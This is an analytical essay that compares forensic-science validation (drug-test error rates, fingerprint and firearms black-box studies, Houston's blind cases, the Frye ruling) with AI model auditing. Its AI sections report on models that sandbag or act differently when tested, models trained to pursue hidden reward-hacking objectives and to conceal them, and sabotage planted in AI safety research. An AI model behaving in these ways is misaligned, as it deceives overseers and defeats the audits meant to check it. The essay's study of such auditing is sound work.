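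Toxicologists may soon have to report their results in the same way. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Test Method Selection, Development, Validation, and Verification in Forensic Toxicology* (2026) is a draft second edition of Standard 036 that was open for public comment until 2 February. Laboratories would have to establish false positive and false negative rates for every method that reports whether a drug is present, which would also help judges who ask about a method's error rate. Under the draft, no one could claim a rate of 0%, and a claim of "no more than 1%" at 95% confidence would need at least 299 samples.

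The draft's table seems to be wrong to let a laboratory make that claim even if one of the 299 samples gives a false result. The formula that produces 299 works only for zero failures. If the true rate were 1%, a laboratory would see one failure or none in 299 samples about 20% of the time, so its confidence would be about 80%, not 95%. To allow for one failure, it would need 473 samples. The 2019 edition remains in use, and OSAC (2026), the body that keeps America's registry of forensic standards, extended that edition's listing for another three years in February.

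The calculation also requires the 300 runs to be independent, and repeated runs of an AI model may not be. An evaluator might write 30 requests and send each ten times. If the model always responds to a given request the same way, the test yields only 30 independent observations, and the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.

Even 300 independent requests represent only what their writers thought to try. Real attackers can try wordings the evaluator never considered, and they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In real use, the model may also have tools or instructions that it lacked in the test.

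Kalkar and colleagues would therefore limit a finding to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, and require a new assessment when the developer updates the model. This resembles the toxicologists' rule about changing a method, but AI products change far more often than laboratory instruments. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an assumption stops being true. Developers who want a certificate to show customers would find this inconvenient, but a certificate is of little use to customers who no longer use the model it covers.

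### Abilities that a test does not reveal

Statistics cannot correct for a model that behaves differently during a test. If a model recognised the 300 requests as a test and refused them for that reason, 3,000 more requests of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Behaving differently under test, sandbagging, poor prompting and too little time for the task all cause false negatives.

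The closest parallel in toxicology to a model hiding an ability is ionisation suppression, which also weakens the signal the tester is looking for. Chemists check for it by adding a known amount of the drug and measuring how much the instrument detects. Auditors can similarly plant a hidden ability in a model, but finding it is only weak evidence that the test is good, because a model might hide its own abilities differently. Chemists don't have this problem, because the methamphetamine they add is the same molecule as the methamphetamine a driver took.

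### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Unlike a toxicologist testing for methamphetamine, AI evaluators often measure properties that have no agreed definition, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

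*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two of the classic checks. Convergent validity means that models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning should tend to do well on others. Those scores should also agree less closely with scores for unrelated abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If a mathematics benchmark tracked reading comprehension as closely as it tracked other mathematics benchmarks, it might mainly be testing whether models understand long questions. These checks can expose a bad benchmark, but benchmarks may also agree because they share a flaw, such as published answers.

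*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of the problem, found widespread weaknesses. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, drawn from a search of more than 46,000 papers from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the 445 papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted some fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the benchmark's design better captured what users wanted.

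Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 27%, the researchers chose at least some of the tasks because they were easy to obtain. Tasks chosen for convenience can distort a score in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because calculators are forbidden. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

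The review covers only papers published up to 2024, and it examines academic benchmarks rather than the tests that developers and auditors use for dangerous abilities. Two reviewers examined 46 of the papers separately, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the percentages depend on who read the papers. But differences between reviewers are unlikely to explain the 16% figure, because checking whether a paper reports any uncertainty takes little judgement.

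### Two coding benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified shows how long an invalid test can stay in use even when people have tried to validate it. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a report of a real software bug and the code from before programmers fixed it. The model changes the code, and hidden automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older one and remove the faulty ones. Three engineers checked each task.

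*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes flaws that had got through the benchmark's screening. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for instance because the model had not guessed the name of a function that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

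The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. It represents 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may contain more. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore have scored around 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left very little room to measure progress.

The second problem was contamination, which means that a model's training data included the tasks or their answers. OpenAI tested one model each from itself, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or specific task details for at least some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. Contamination raises scores and over-strict tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two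 errors to cancel out.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Copying is another possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

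OpenAI has an interest in finding faulty tests, because tests that reject correct answers make its models look worse. But it also reported contamination in its own model, and an outsider reached a similar conclusion about the newer benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The range is lower than OpenAI's figure partly because OpenAI also counted tests that were too easy to pass.

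These benchmarks mattered for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI's safety framework includes tracking progress in autonomous software engineering. The company found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after releasing it, whereas a toxicology laboratory is supposed to find its method's flaws before the first case. The second audit was possible because the tasks were public and anyone could inspect them. An auditor's private test would be harder to contaminate but harder for outsiders to check, so an independent reviewer should examine its tasks and scoring in confidence.

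### Guidance from NIST and the AI institutes

Official guidance for AI evaluation is newer and much less specific than Standard 036. NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about testing language models with benchmarks. The draft described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", and adopting its guidance is voluntary.

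A second draft followed in August. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design evaluations for their own purposes. Tailoring evaluations this way makes sense because a hospital and a bank need to know different things about the same model. It also makes comparison harder, since two auditors could follow the method and end up with entirely different tests.

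To prevent contamination, NIST also runs a programme, begun in August, that tests models on data it withholds from developers (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, so it does not yet help auditors concerned with hacking or biological weapons.

In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes from several countries, published a guide to good practice. The guide does not cover building an evaluation, interpreting the results, or attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, which are the parts of an audit where validity is most in doubt. It also leaves the problems specific to testing AI agents to other documents.

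The institutes have also tested models together. In an exercise led by Singapore, they gave two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, covering five kinds of harm. The strength of the models' safeguards varied between languages, and so did how reliably an AI model could grade the answers in place of a person. The exercise is evidence that a safety result in English may not hold in Telugu or Kiswahili, but it does not show how closely two institutes would agree about the same model. To find that out, several institutes would have to run the same test separately on identical copies of a model and compare their scores, as toxicology laboratories compare results on portions of the same blood sample.

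### Toxicology's checks and their AI counterparts

Most of the checks in Standard 036 have at least a partial counterpart in AI evaluation. The largest gap is calibration. A chemist can calibrate a test with samples that contain known amounts of a drug, but nobody has a set of reference models whose level of danger is known. An evaluator who finds that a model solved 62% of the tasks therefore has no accepted way to estimate from that score how much the model would help a criminal.

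| Toxicology check | Error it prevents | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Readings that are consistently too high or low | Checking automatic scores against expert judgement | Partly; experts may disagree about the right answer |
| Precision | Trusting a reading that would change on repetition | Repeated runs, varied prompts and confidence intervals | Yes, but few benchmark papers report uncertainty |
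| Calibration model | Converting a signal into the wrong concentration | Converting a score into a level of real-world danger | None |
| Limit of detection | Reporting noise as a drug | The lowest failure rate that the number of runs could reveal | Yes for random failures; none for hidden abilities |
| Lower limit of quantitation | Giving a figure for an amount too small to measure | The lowest level of ability that a score can measure reliably | None agreed |
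| Interference | Mistaking another substance for the drug | Checks for memorised answers, shortcuts and confusing formats | Partly |
| Ionisation suppression | Missing or underestimating a drug | Planting a hidden ability and checking that the test finds it | Partly; real hidden abilities may differ |
| Carryover | Blaming one person for another's sample | Clearing files and memory between runs | Yes |
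| Confirmation by a different principle | Relying on one test's mistake | Retraining the model or examining its internals after a behavioural test | Partly; nobody has shown that the errors are independent |
| None; a drug cannot recognise a test | | Checking whether the model behaves differently when tested | No validated method |

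## Testing examiners on cases with known answers

Toxicologists can validate a drug test by checking the instrument and each written step, but fingerprint comparison has few written steps. An examiner looks at two prints and judges whether they came from the same finger, so researchers have to test the examiner, using prints whose source they already know. Much of AI auditing also depends on judgement. Two auditors with the same model and tools may try different prompts, notice different oddities and reach different conclusions.

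### Valid in principle and valid in a case

The best-known argument for such tests is in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), by the scientists and engineers on President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The report examines methods for deciding whether two things came from the same source, such as a bullet from a crime scene and one fired from a suspect's gun.

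PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if experiments show that the same examiner gets the same answer twice, that different examiners agree, and that the answers are right often enough for the method's intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case can use it reliably and did so. A court could have excellent evidence that fingerprint examiners are usually right but no evidence about how reliable the testifying examiner is.

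PCAST accepted only black-box studies as evidence of foundational validity for a method that depends on judgement. In these studies, researchers give many examiners cases with known answers and count the errors, without studying how the examiners decide. PCAST wanted more than one research group to do such studies. It did not accept experience as a substitute, because examiners rarely find out who really left a print and so cannot learn from their mistakes. It did not accept certificates or accreditation either, since pseudosciences can have them too.

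The firearms examiners' professional association holds that two marks came from the same tool if they are in "sufficient agreement", and that agreement is sufficient when it is a "practical impossibility" for another tool to have made the mark. PCAST objected that this definition is circular. It amounts to telling examiners to declare a match when they feel sure of one, and only testing can show how often they are wrong when they feel sure.

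Many forensic organisations replied that a method could be shown to work in other ways, but according to PCAST (2017), none named one. The Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies. PCAST asked for them and reviewed more than 400 papers that 26 respondents had cited. In December 2016, the department told PCAST that it had no studies to add. An abstract published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2018) criticised PCAST's report because it had not been peer reviewed and had followed no protocol for searching the literature. Both are reasonable criticisms of the report, but neither provides another way to measure accuracy.

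A group of fingerprint specialists had a more practical objection, that black-box studies would use up money needed to replace human judgement with measurement. PCAST largely agreed for methods that already had good studies, such as fingerprint analysis. It had found only one properly designed study of firearms analysis, and it concluded that the method did not yet meet the scientific standard.

### Six false matches in the FBI's fingerprint study

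*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the first large test of fingerprint examiners, run by the FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research company. Each of 169 working examiners received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. One print in each pair was a latent, the often smudged kind that people leave on objects, and the other came from a known person. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. For the other 224, which paired prints from different fingers, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that closely resembled the latent, because easy pairs would have overstated the examiners' accuracy.

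The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches. Although 85% of the examiners made at least one such exclusion, 65% said they were unaware of having made one since their training. This supports PCAST's point that casework is a poor way for examiners to learn.

Six errors are too few for a precise rate. If every comparison had the same independent chance of error, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.3%. The other large study that PCAST relied on, by the Miami-Dade police laboratory, had a false positive rate of 4.2%, though many of those errors may have been clerical. Ulery and colleagues also tested only one stage of the work, leaving out the second examiner who would normally check an identification.

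No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six. Some false exclusions would have been harder to catch. In one pair, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded a true match because the known print was badly distorted. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, later retested examiners on some of the same pairs. The examiners repeated none of the four false identifications retested, but 30% of the false exclusions. A second opinion is better at catching lapses than errors caused by misleading evidence.

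The 2011 study also compared certified examiners with others. The certified ones reached a definite conclusion more often but were not significantly more accurate.

### Firearms examiners and the inconclusive answer

The FBI then sponsored a similar study of firearms examiners with the Ames Laboratory, a government research centre in Iowa. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports how 173 volunteers performed on 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. For each comparison, an examiner received two items fired from the same gun and had to say whether that gun had also fired an item of unknown origin. About a third of the sets were true matches. The researchers made the task hard by choosing guns that mark ammunition poorly or were made consecutively, and by using steel ammunition, which takes marks less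 well than brass.

Monson and colleagues estimated false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and false negative rates of 2.87% and 1.87%, respectively. Examiners differed widely. About 80% made no errors on bullets, while the worst performer wrongly matched four of 18 sets that came from different guns. Thirteen examiners made nearly half of all the errors.

Examiners could also answer "inconclusive", and often did. When the bullets came from different guns, examiners said so only 34% of the time and answered "inconclusive" 65% of the time. The error rate calculated from the published counts varies greatly depending on how one treats the inconclusive answers.

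| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False positive rate for bullets | False positive rate for cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, but not as errors | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) |
| Leave them out altogether | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 26 of 1,401 (1.9%) |
| Count them as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 1,460 of 2,835 (51%) |

Monson and colleagues used the first treatment. They argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so the answer cannot be false. Marks are often too faint or damaged to support a conclusion, and an examiner who admits this does better than one who guesses. Counting such answers as errors would also group them, though they convict nobody, with mistakes that might convict an innocent person.

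Critics object that the first treatment lets examiners avoid errors by not answering. *The Neglected Error* (2024) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Scurich as saying that inconclusives are not "a pass", and notes that there is still no agreement on how to count them. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) argues for leaving them out. In the handwriting study it criticises, doing so raised the false positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. The change was much smaller than in the firearms study because the handwriting examiners had called fewer comparisons inconclusive.

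The critics would have a stronger case if examiners answered "inconclusive" more readily in tests than at work, and there is some sign that they do. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, the median examiner reported that 20% of their cases end inconclusively, whereas about half of all bullet comparisons in the FBI study did. But the FBI study's researchers had picked difficult guns and ammunition, which could explain much of the gap.

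Both sides are partly right, and no single percentage can settle the matter. The 0.7% measures how often examiners wrongly identify a gun as the source. A defendant would also want to know how often they can rule out a gun that wasn't the source, which is only about a third of the time. The sensible course is to publish all the counts, as Monson and colleagues did.

The counts also suggest that a juror should treat "inconclusive" as mild evidence for the defence. Examiners gave that answer for 65% of the bullets from different guns but only 20% of those from the same gun, so in this study it was about three times as likely when the guns were different. Lund and Iyer, two NIST statisticians, recommend this kind of reasoning in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024). They argue that calling a method "validated" leaves out what a listener most needs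 to know, which is how many tests the expert took, under what conditions and with what results. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* similarly treats the validity of fingerprint examination as a matter of degree. An AI auditor's report could likewise give the auditor's record on test cases, including the number left undecided.

### Volunteers and missing answers

An error rate also depends on who takes the test and which questions they finish. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, argue that relying on volunteers and leaving out unfinished questions probably make the published rates too low. Every black-box study they knew of had used volunteers, who may be more confident or more careful than their colleagues. In the firearms study, 256 examiners expressed interest and 173 took part.

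The statisticians Khan and Carriquiry collected the CVs of 60 firearms witnesses to see whether the study's participants resembled the experts who appear in court. An earlier account of the study had listed two conditions for taking part, belonging to the main professional association and working for a public employer, and only 38% of the witnesses met both. However, Monson and colleagues later wrote that membership was not required, and 18 of their participants said that their laboratories were not accredited. The sample was apparently broader than Khan and Carriquiry supposed, though it still consisted of volunteers.

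Missing answers may matter more. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that examiners left about 35% of the bullet comparisons unanswered across all stages of the firearms study. These gaps would do little harm if they were random, but if examiners tend to skip the hard comparisons, or if weaker examiners skip more, many errors go uncounted.

They looked for such a pattern in a palm-print study that had released more of its data. Examiners who worked outside the United States made half of its false identifications. They were 19% of the 197 examiners analysed but 29% of those who left more than half of their answers blank. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories, who also made more errors, left more answers blank too. But two other traits associated with higher error rates were not linked to leaving answers blank. The evidence is weak, because the two links found had p-values of 4.9% and 3.1% and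 came from four tests.

Khan and Carriquiry also ran a simulation to estimate how large the effect could be. It had 173 examiners and about 18% of the answers missing, and they varied how often examiners skipped comparisons they would have got wrong. When examiners skipped 87% of those comparisons, the remaining answers gave a false positive rate of 0.7%, the same as in the real firearms study, but the true rate in the simulation was 3.6%.

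The 3.6% comes from a simulation and is not the real error rate of firearms examiners, although people sometimes quote it that way. The two statisticians chose the simulation's assumptions to illustrate what the published figures could not rule out. They also report that data released later do not fit the simulation, because every false identification in those data came from an examiner who had answered every item.

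Monson and colleagues reply that nobody has shown volunteers to be better than other examiners. They add that features of the study such as the difficult ammunition and the lack of a second examiner to check the work should have raised the error rate. They also found no significant difference in accuracy between examiners who withdrew early and those who stayed.

This defence is fair, but it does not fully answer the objection, which is about the missing answers. The researchers could compare only the answers they received. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the public data do not list which comparisons each examiner left blank. Releasing that list would take little work. Future studies could also invite a random sample of an association's members and record who refuses.

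According to *A call for open science in forensics*, the firearms results first appeared in October 2020 as a report on a government website. Khan and Carriquiry note that lawyers were citing the results in criminal trials before any journal had reviewed them.

### Disguised samples in drug-testing laboratories

Even a study with no missing answers measures how examiners perform in general, and the firearms examiners varied widely. Assessing one examiner or laboratory requires a proficiency test. Accredited laboratories take these tests regularly but usually know when they are being tested. The tests may also be too easy. PCAST quotes the president of the leading American supplier of forensic proficiency tests as saying, "Easy tests are favored by the community."

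A 1985 experiment showed how much a laboratory's performance can change when it does not know it is being tested. *Crisis in Drug Testing*, by Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the federal Centers for Disease Control, appeared in the medical journal JAMA and examined 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics, which treat people addicted to heroin. The researchers prepared samples with known contents, and the clinics sent them in as if they came from patients.

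The laboratories did badly. Individual laboratories missed 19% to 100% of the samples containing amphetamines and 0% to 100% of those containing cocaine. False positives were generally rarer, but one laboratory reported methadone in 66% of the samples that had none. The same laboratories did better on samples they knew were tests, and the researchers concluded that the laboratories took more care with those. Small sample sizes may explain the most extreme rates, but probably not the general pattern.

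The federal government soon had reason to worry about such errors, because it began testing its own employees for drugs after President Ronald Reagan ordered it in 1986. Rules issued in 1988 required agencies to include disguised test samples among those they sent to laboratories. For the first 90 days of a contract, test samples had to make up at least half of what an agency sent to a laboratory, up to 500. After that the share fell to 10%, up to 250 a quarter. About 80% of the test samples contained no drugs, because the main fear was that a false positive would end an innocent person's career. The government later reduced the required share of test samples further, and the Department of Transportation dropped its own version of the requirement from 2018.

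The test samples were easy to disguise because urine samples look much alike and the agency already controlled what it sent. A fake shooting is harder because it needs a gun, fired cartridges, a police report and a case number, and the examiner may telephone the detective. In 2016 PCAST thought requiring blind tests was unrealistic, but expected them to be in wide use in large laboratories within five years. That did not happen, though one laboratory had already started using them.

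### Houston's fake cases

The Houston Forensic Science Center took over the city's police laboratory in 2014 and began sending its own analysts fake cases the next year. Staff in its quality division make the evidence, package it like real evidence and submit it with help from the police. Case managers deal with detectives, so analysts seldom speak to detectives themselves and have fewer chances to discover that a case is fake. An analyst who spots a fake can win a gift card, which helps the quality staff learn which fakes are unconvincing.

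Hundl, Neuman and colleagues reported the early results in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2020). From 2015 to 2018, the quality division submitted 973 blind samples in fields including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts finished 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests, which answers the objection that analysts would always recognise blind samples.

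Later reports covered accuracy. In firearms, examiners reached 570 conclusions in 51 fake cases by June 2021, and the laboratory judged none of them unsatisfactory. However, 40% of the comparisons that had a definite true answer ended as inconclusive. Unlike the volunteers in the FBI study, these examiners thought they were doing real work, so a wish to score well on a test cannot explain all inconclusive answers. In about two and a half years of fingerprint cases, examiners made no false identifications among 376 prints, but they did make other errors. The computer search listed the right person as a candidate only 42% of the time when that person was in the database. An ordinary proficiency test would not reveal this weakness, because examiners receive both prints and do not search a database.

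The main difficulty with blind tests is the labour they require. Quality staff have to invent cases that will stand up to inspection, and analysts spend time on evidence that isn't from a real crime. If one case in 20 is a test, the laboratory gives up roughly 5% of its capacity, which is a lot for one with a backlog. Blind testing also requires police who will help and managers willing to publish the results. Most laboratories lack at least one of these. According to a federal census, only about a tenth of publicly funded crime laboratories used blind tests in 2014.

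### Searching AI models for planted flaws

AI researchers have begun to run similar tests by training a model to have a flaw and asking others to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. For instance, after training on invented research papers in which reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the model began adding chocolate where it did not belong. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

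Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden objective. Three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, as a customer would, and it failed.

Auditors probably need deep access, but that claim needs better evidence than this result, which is often taken as proof. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The result also doesn't separate the value of seeing inside the model from that of reading the training data. The data included the invented papers, so a good search could turn up something close to the answer.

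*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested automated auditors on a much larger set of 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave four models for each behaviour.

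The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which had a second AI write many texts for the model to continue.

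Results varied widely around that average. With the same tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but the tool helped only modestly with models that had learned from conversations. These gains largely disappeared when models were trained more strongly not to confess. Tools for looking inside the model generally did worse than the best ways of prompting it, and one of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22%. These results complicate the usual lesson from the four teams, although a stronger auditor might make better use of the same tools.

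The choice of flaws also affected which tools looked good. Using ordinary conversation, the agent noticed an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it received summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the model, the figures changed to 37 and 41. A test would therefore favour ordinary conversation if most of its models had the first flaw, and the summaries if most had the second.

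AuditBench cannot measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Firearms researchers made a related mistake in "closed-set" studies, in which the right gun was always among the choices. According to PCAST, those studies underestimated false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold. A planted-flaw test should therefore include clean models, and auditors should not know how many.

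The newest test, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), compared human auditors with two AI models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. They audited records of AI safety research, some of which contained deliberate sabotage, with 33 kinds planted in all. Each model audited every record twice and at least partly identified 17 of the 33. The human auditors also found 17, but only after three to six human audits of each record were pooled. With half marks for partial answers, the people scored 47%, Fable 5.1 scored 45.5% and Astra 42.4%, which works out to 14 kinds fully identified by the people, 13 by Fable and 11 by Astra.

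Individual AI reports were probably better than individual human ones at identifying the sabotage, even though the AI auditors could not run experiments to check their suspicions. AI auditors are also attractive because they cost far less per audit than experts and can repeat the work many times. But the two AI models and the pooled human auditors each missed about half of the sabotage. The researchers also warn that the auditors could not tell sabotaged work from honest work well enough to be useful where sabotage is rare. In that situation, most of the work they flag could be honest, just as most positive drug tests can be false when few samples contain the drug.

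### Planted flaws and natural ones

A fingerprint examiner's test score bears fairly directly on casework because the test uses real fingerprints. A flaw planted in an AI model only imitates one that arises in ordinary training. Testers usually plant a flaw that can be described in one sentence, because otherwise nobody could mark the answers. A flaw from ordinary training might be vaguer, such as a slight tendency to overstate success that grows with the length of the task.

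The method used to plant a behaviour can also leave clues. In AuditBench, the same behaviour was much easier to find if the model had learned it from documents, even though the finished models behaved similarly. Ordinary training might leave fewer clues than either planting method, or different ones. An auditor in a test also knows that something is probably wrong, so they will keep looking when an auditor of a real product might stop.

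Software engineers sometimes estimate how many bugs remain in a program by planting some and counting how many the testers find. Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted bugs and six natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the six are about three quarters of the natural bugs, so around two remain. If the natural bugs are harder to find, dozens more could remain. The same method would work for estimating how many flaws an AI audit missed, but it would also give too low a number if the real flaws were harder to find than the planted ones.

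This weakness would shrink if someone tracked the flaws discovered after each audit. If an auditor found 90% of planted flaws but repeatedly missed problems that users discovered within months, the 90% score would be misleading. A useful record of later discoveries would take years to build, because auditors examine few frontier models and some flaws may never surface. In the meantime, planted flaws can still identify bad auditors, since an auditor who cannot find a flaw that researchers made findable is unlikely to find one that arose unintentionally.

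### What a proficiency programme would need

A small test can mislead even if the planted flaws are realistic. Suppose one auditor finds 18 of 20 flaws and another finds 15. The test cannot show which auditor is better, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap too much, running from about 68% to 99% for the first and from about 51% to 91% for the second. But a customer who saw them ranked at 90% and 75% would probably hire the first.

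Giving both auditors the same 20 flaws ensures that neither gets a harder set, but 20 flaws are still too few to show reliably that an auditor who finds 18 is better than one who finds 15. The evidence is strongest when the second auditor misses the two flaws that the first missed and three more. Even then, the auditors differ on only three flaws, and if they were equally good, all three would favour the same one by chance a quarter of the time. With separate sets, a tester would need about 100 flaws per auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between auditors who find 90% and 75% of flaws.

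Testing auditors on clean models as well would require more audits. An auditor who examined 59 clean models without a false alarm could claim a false alarm rate below 5%, at 95% confidence. With the 100 flawed models, that makes 159 audits. If each took a human team three days, as in the hidden-objective experiment, the team would need 477 days, or nearly two working years. Automated auditors could finish much sooner, so the first reliable rankings will probably be of software rather than people.

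For human teams, a test of 20 flaws could not rank good auditors, but it would still keep out very weak ones. With a pass mark of 12, an auditor who finds 80% of such flaws on average would pass 99% of the time, and one who finds 30% would pass about 0.5% of the time.

An organisation would have to run these tests properly, and an accreditor can assess it against ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency test providers. The provider has to fix the design and statistical analysis in advance, establish the right answers, and give participants equivalent items that do not change during the test. It also has to prevent collusion, keep results confidential and hear appeals.

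Giving every examinee the same test material is easier with AI than with blood, because every auditor can receive an exact copy of the same model. A toxicology provider must show that each vial holds the same concentration and that the drug does not break down in the post. Establishing the right answer is harder with AI, because the provider would have to confirm that the planted flaw appears, and how often. Training can also create unintended flaws, and an auditor who found one would deserve credit, so experts should look into unexpected findings before marking them wrong.

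The test conditions should also match real audits. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers restrict what evaluators can see and demand results very quickly. An auditor who scores well with full access and three days may do much worse with only a customer's access and one afternoon. The provider should therefore test both and report the scores separately.

Blind tests would be the most informative and the hardest to arrange. An auditor hired to examine a frontier model would recognise a small substitute. A developer could instead plant a flaw in a copy of its own new model and hand that over as the real one, with only a regulator and a few employees knowing. The regulator would have to choose the flaw, because a developer could pick an easy one to make a favoured auditor look good. Everyone involved would also have to be sure the flawed copy never reached customers.

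Finally, the provider would need a steady supply of new flaws. PCAST wanted testers to publish their problems after each test, so that other scientists could judge whether they were fair. Sheshadri and colleagues have gone further and released all their models and training data. This helps research, but auditors can now practise on those 56 models, so a high score on them will mean less each year.

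## How courts decide which expert evidence to admit

An auditor's record of finding planted flaws is useful only if someone insists on seeing it, and judges can do so. When one side in a lawsuit objects to the other side's expert, the judge decides whether the jury will hear that expert. American judges have disagreed for a century about how to make that decision.

### The lie test in Frye v. United States

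In 1922 James Frye stood trial in Washington, D.C., for murdering a doctor. He had confessed and then recanted. His lawyers called William Marston, a psychologist who believed that the effort of lying raises a person's blood pressure. Marston had measured Frye's blood pressure while questioning him and was ready to testify that his denials were truthful. The judge refused to hear this evidence and would not let Marston repeat the test in front of the jury. The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

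The appeal court upheld the ruling in 1923. It held that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and physiologists and psychologists did not yet accept Marston's test. Under this rule, judges do not have to evaluate the science themselves, only find out whether experts in the field accept it. However, courts must exclude a sound new method until those experts accept it.

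A more serious weakness is that the result depends on whose acceptance the judge considers. The Frye court looked to physiologists and psychologists, few of whom had any stake in lie tests. If it had considered only people who gave lie tests for a living, Marston would presumably have been allowed to testify. Nearly all firearms examiners accept firearms examination, and judges who treated practitioners as the whole field also admitted bite-mark analysis and other methods that later proved unsound.

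California's Supreme Court confronted this problem in *People v. Kelly* (1976), which concerned voiceprints, charts of a voice's frequencies that examiners used to identify speakers. The only witness who testified that scientists accepted the method was a police officer who had built his career on it. The court doubted that he could impartially represent scientists' views and ruled that the evidence should not have been admitted. A judge asking about AI auditing would have similar trouble finding neutral experts, because many of the few qualified evaluators work for developers.

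### Daubert and the Bendectin cases

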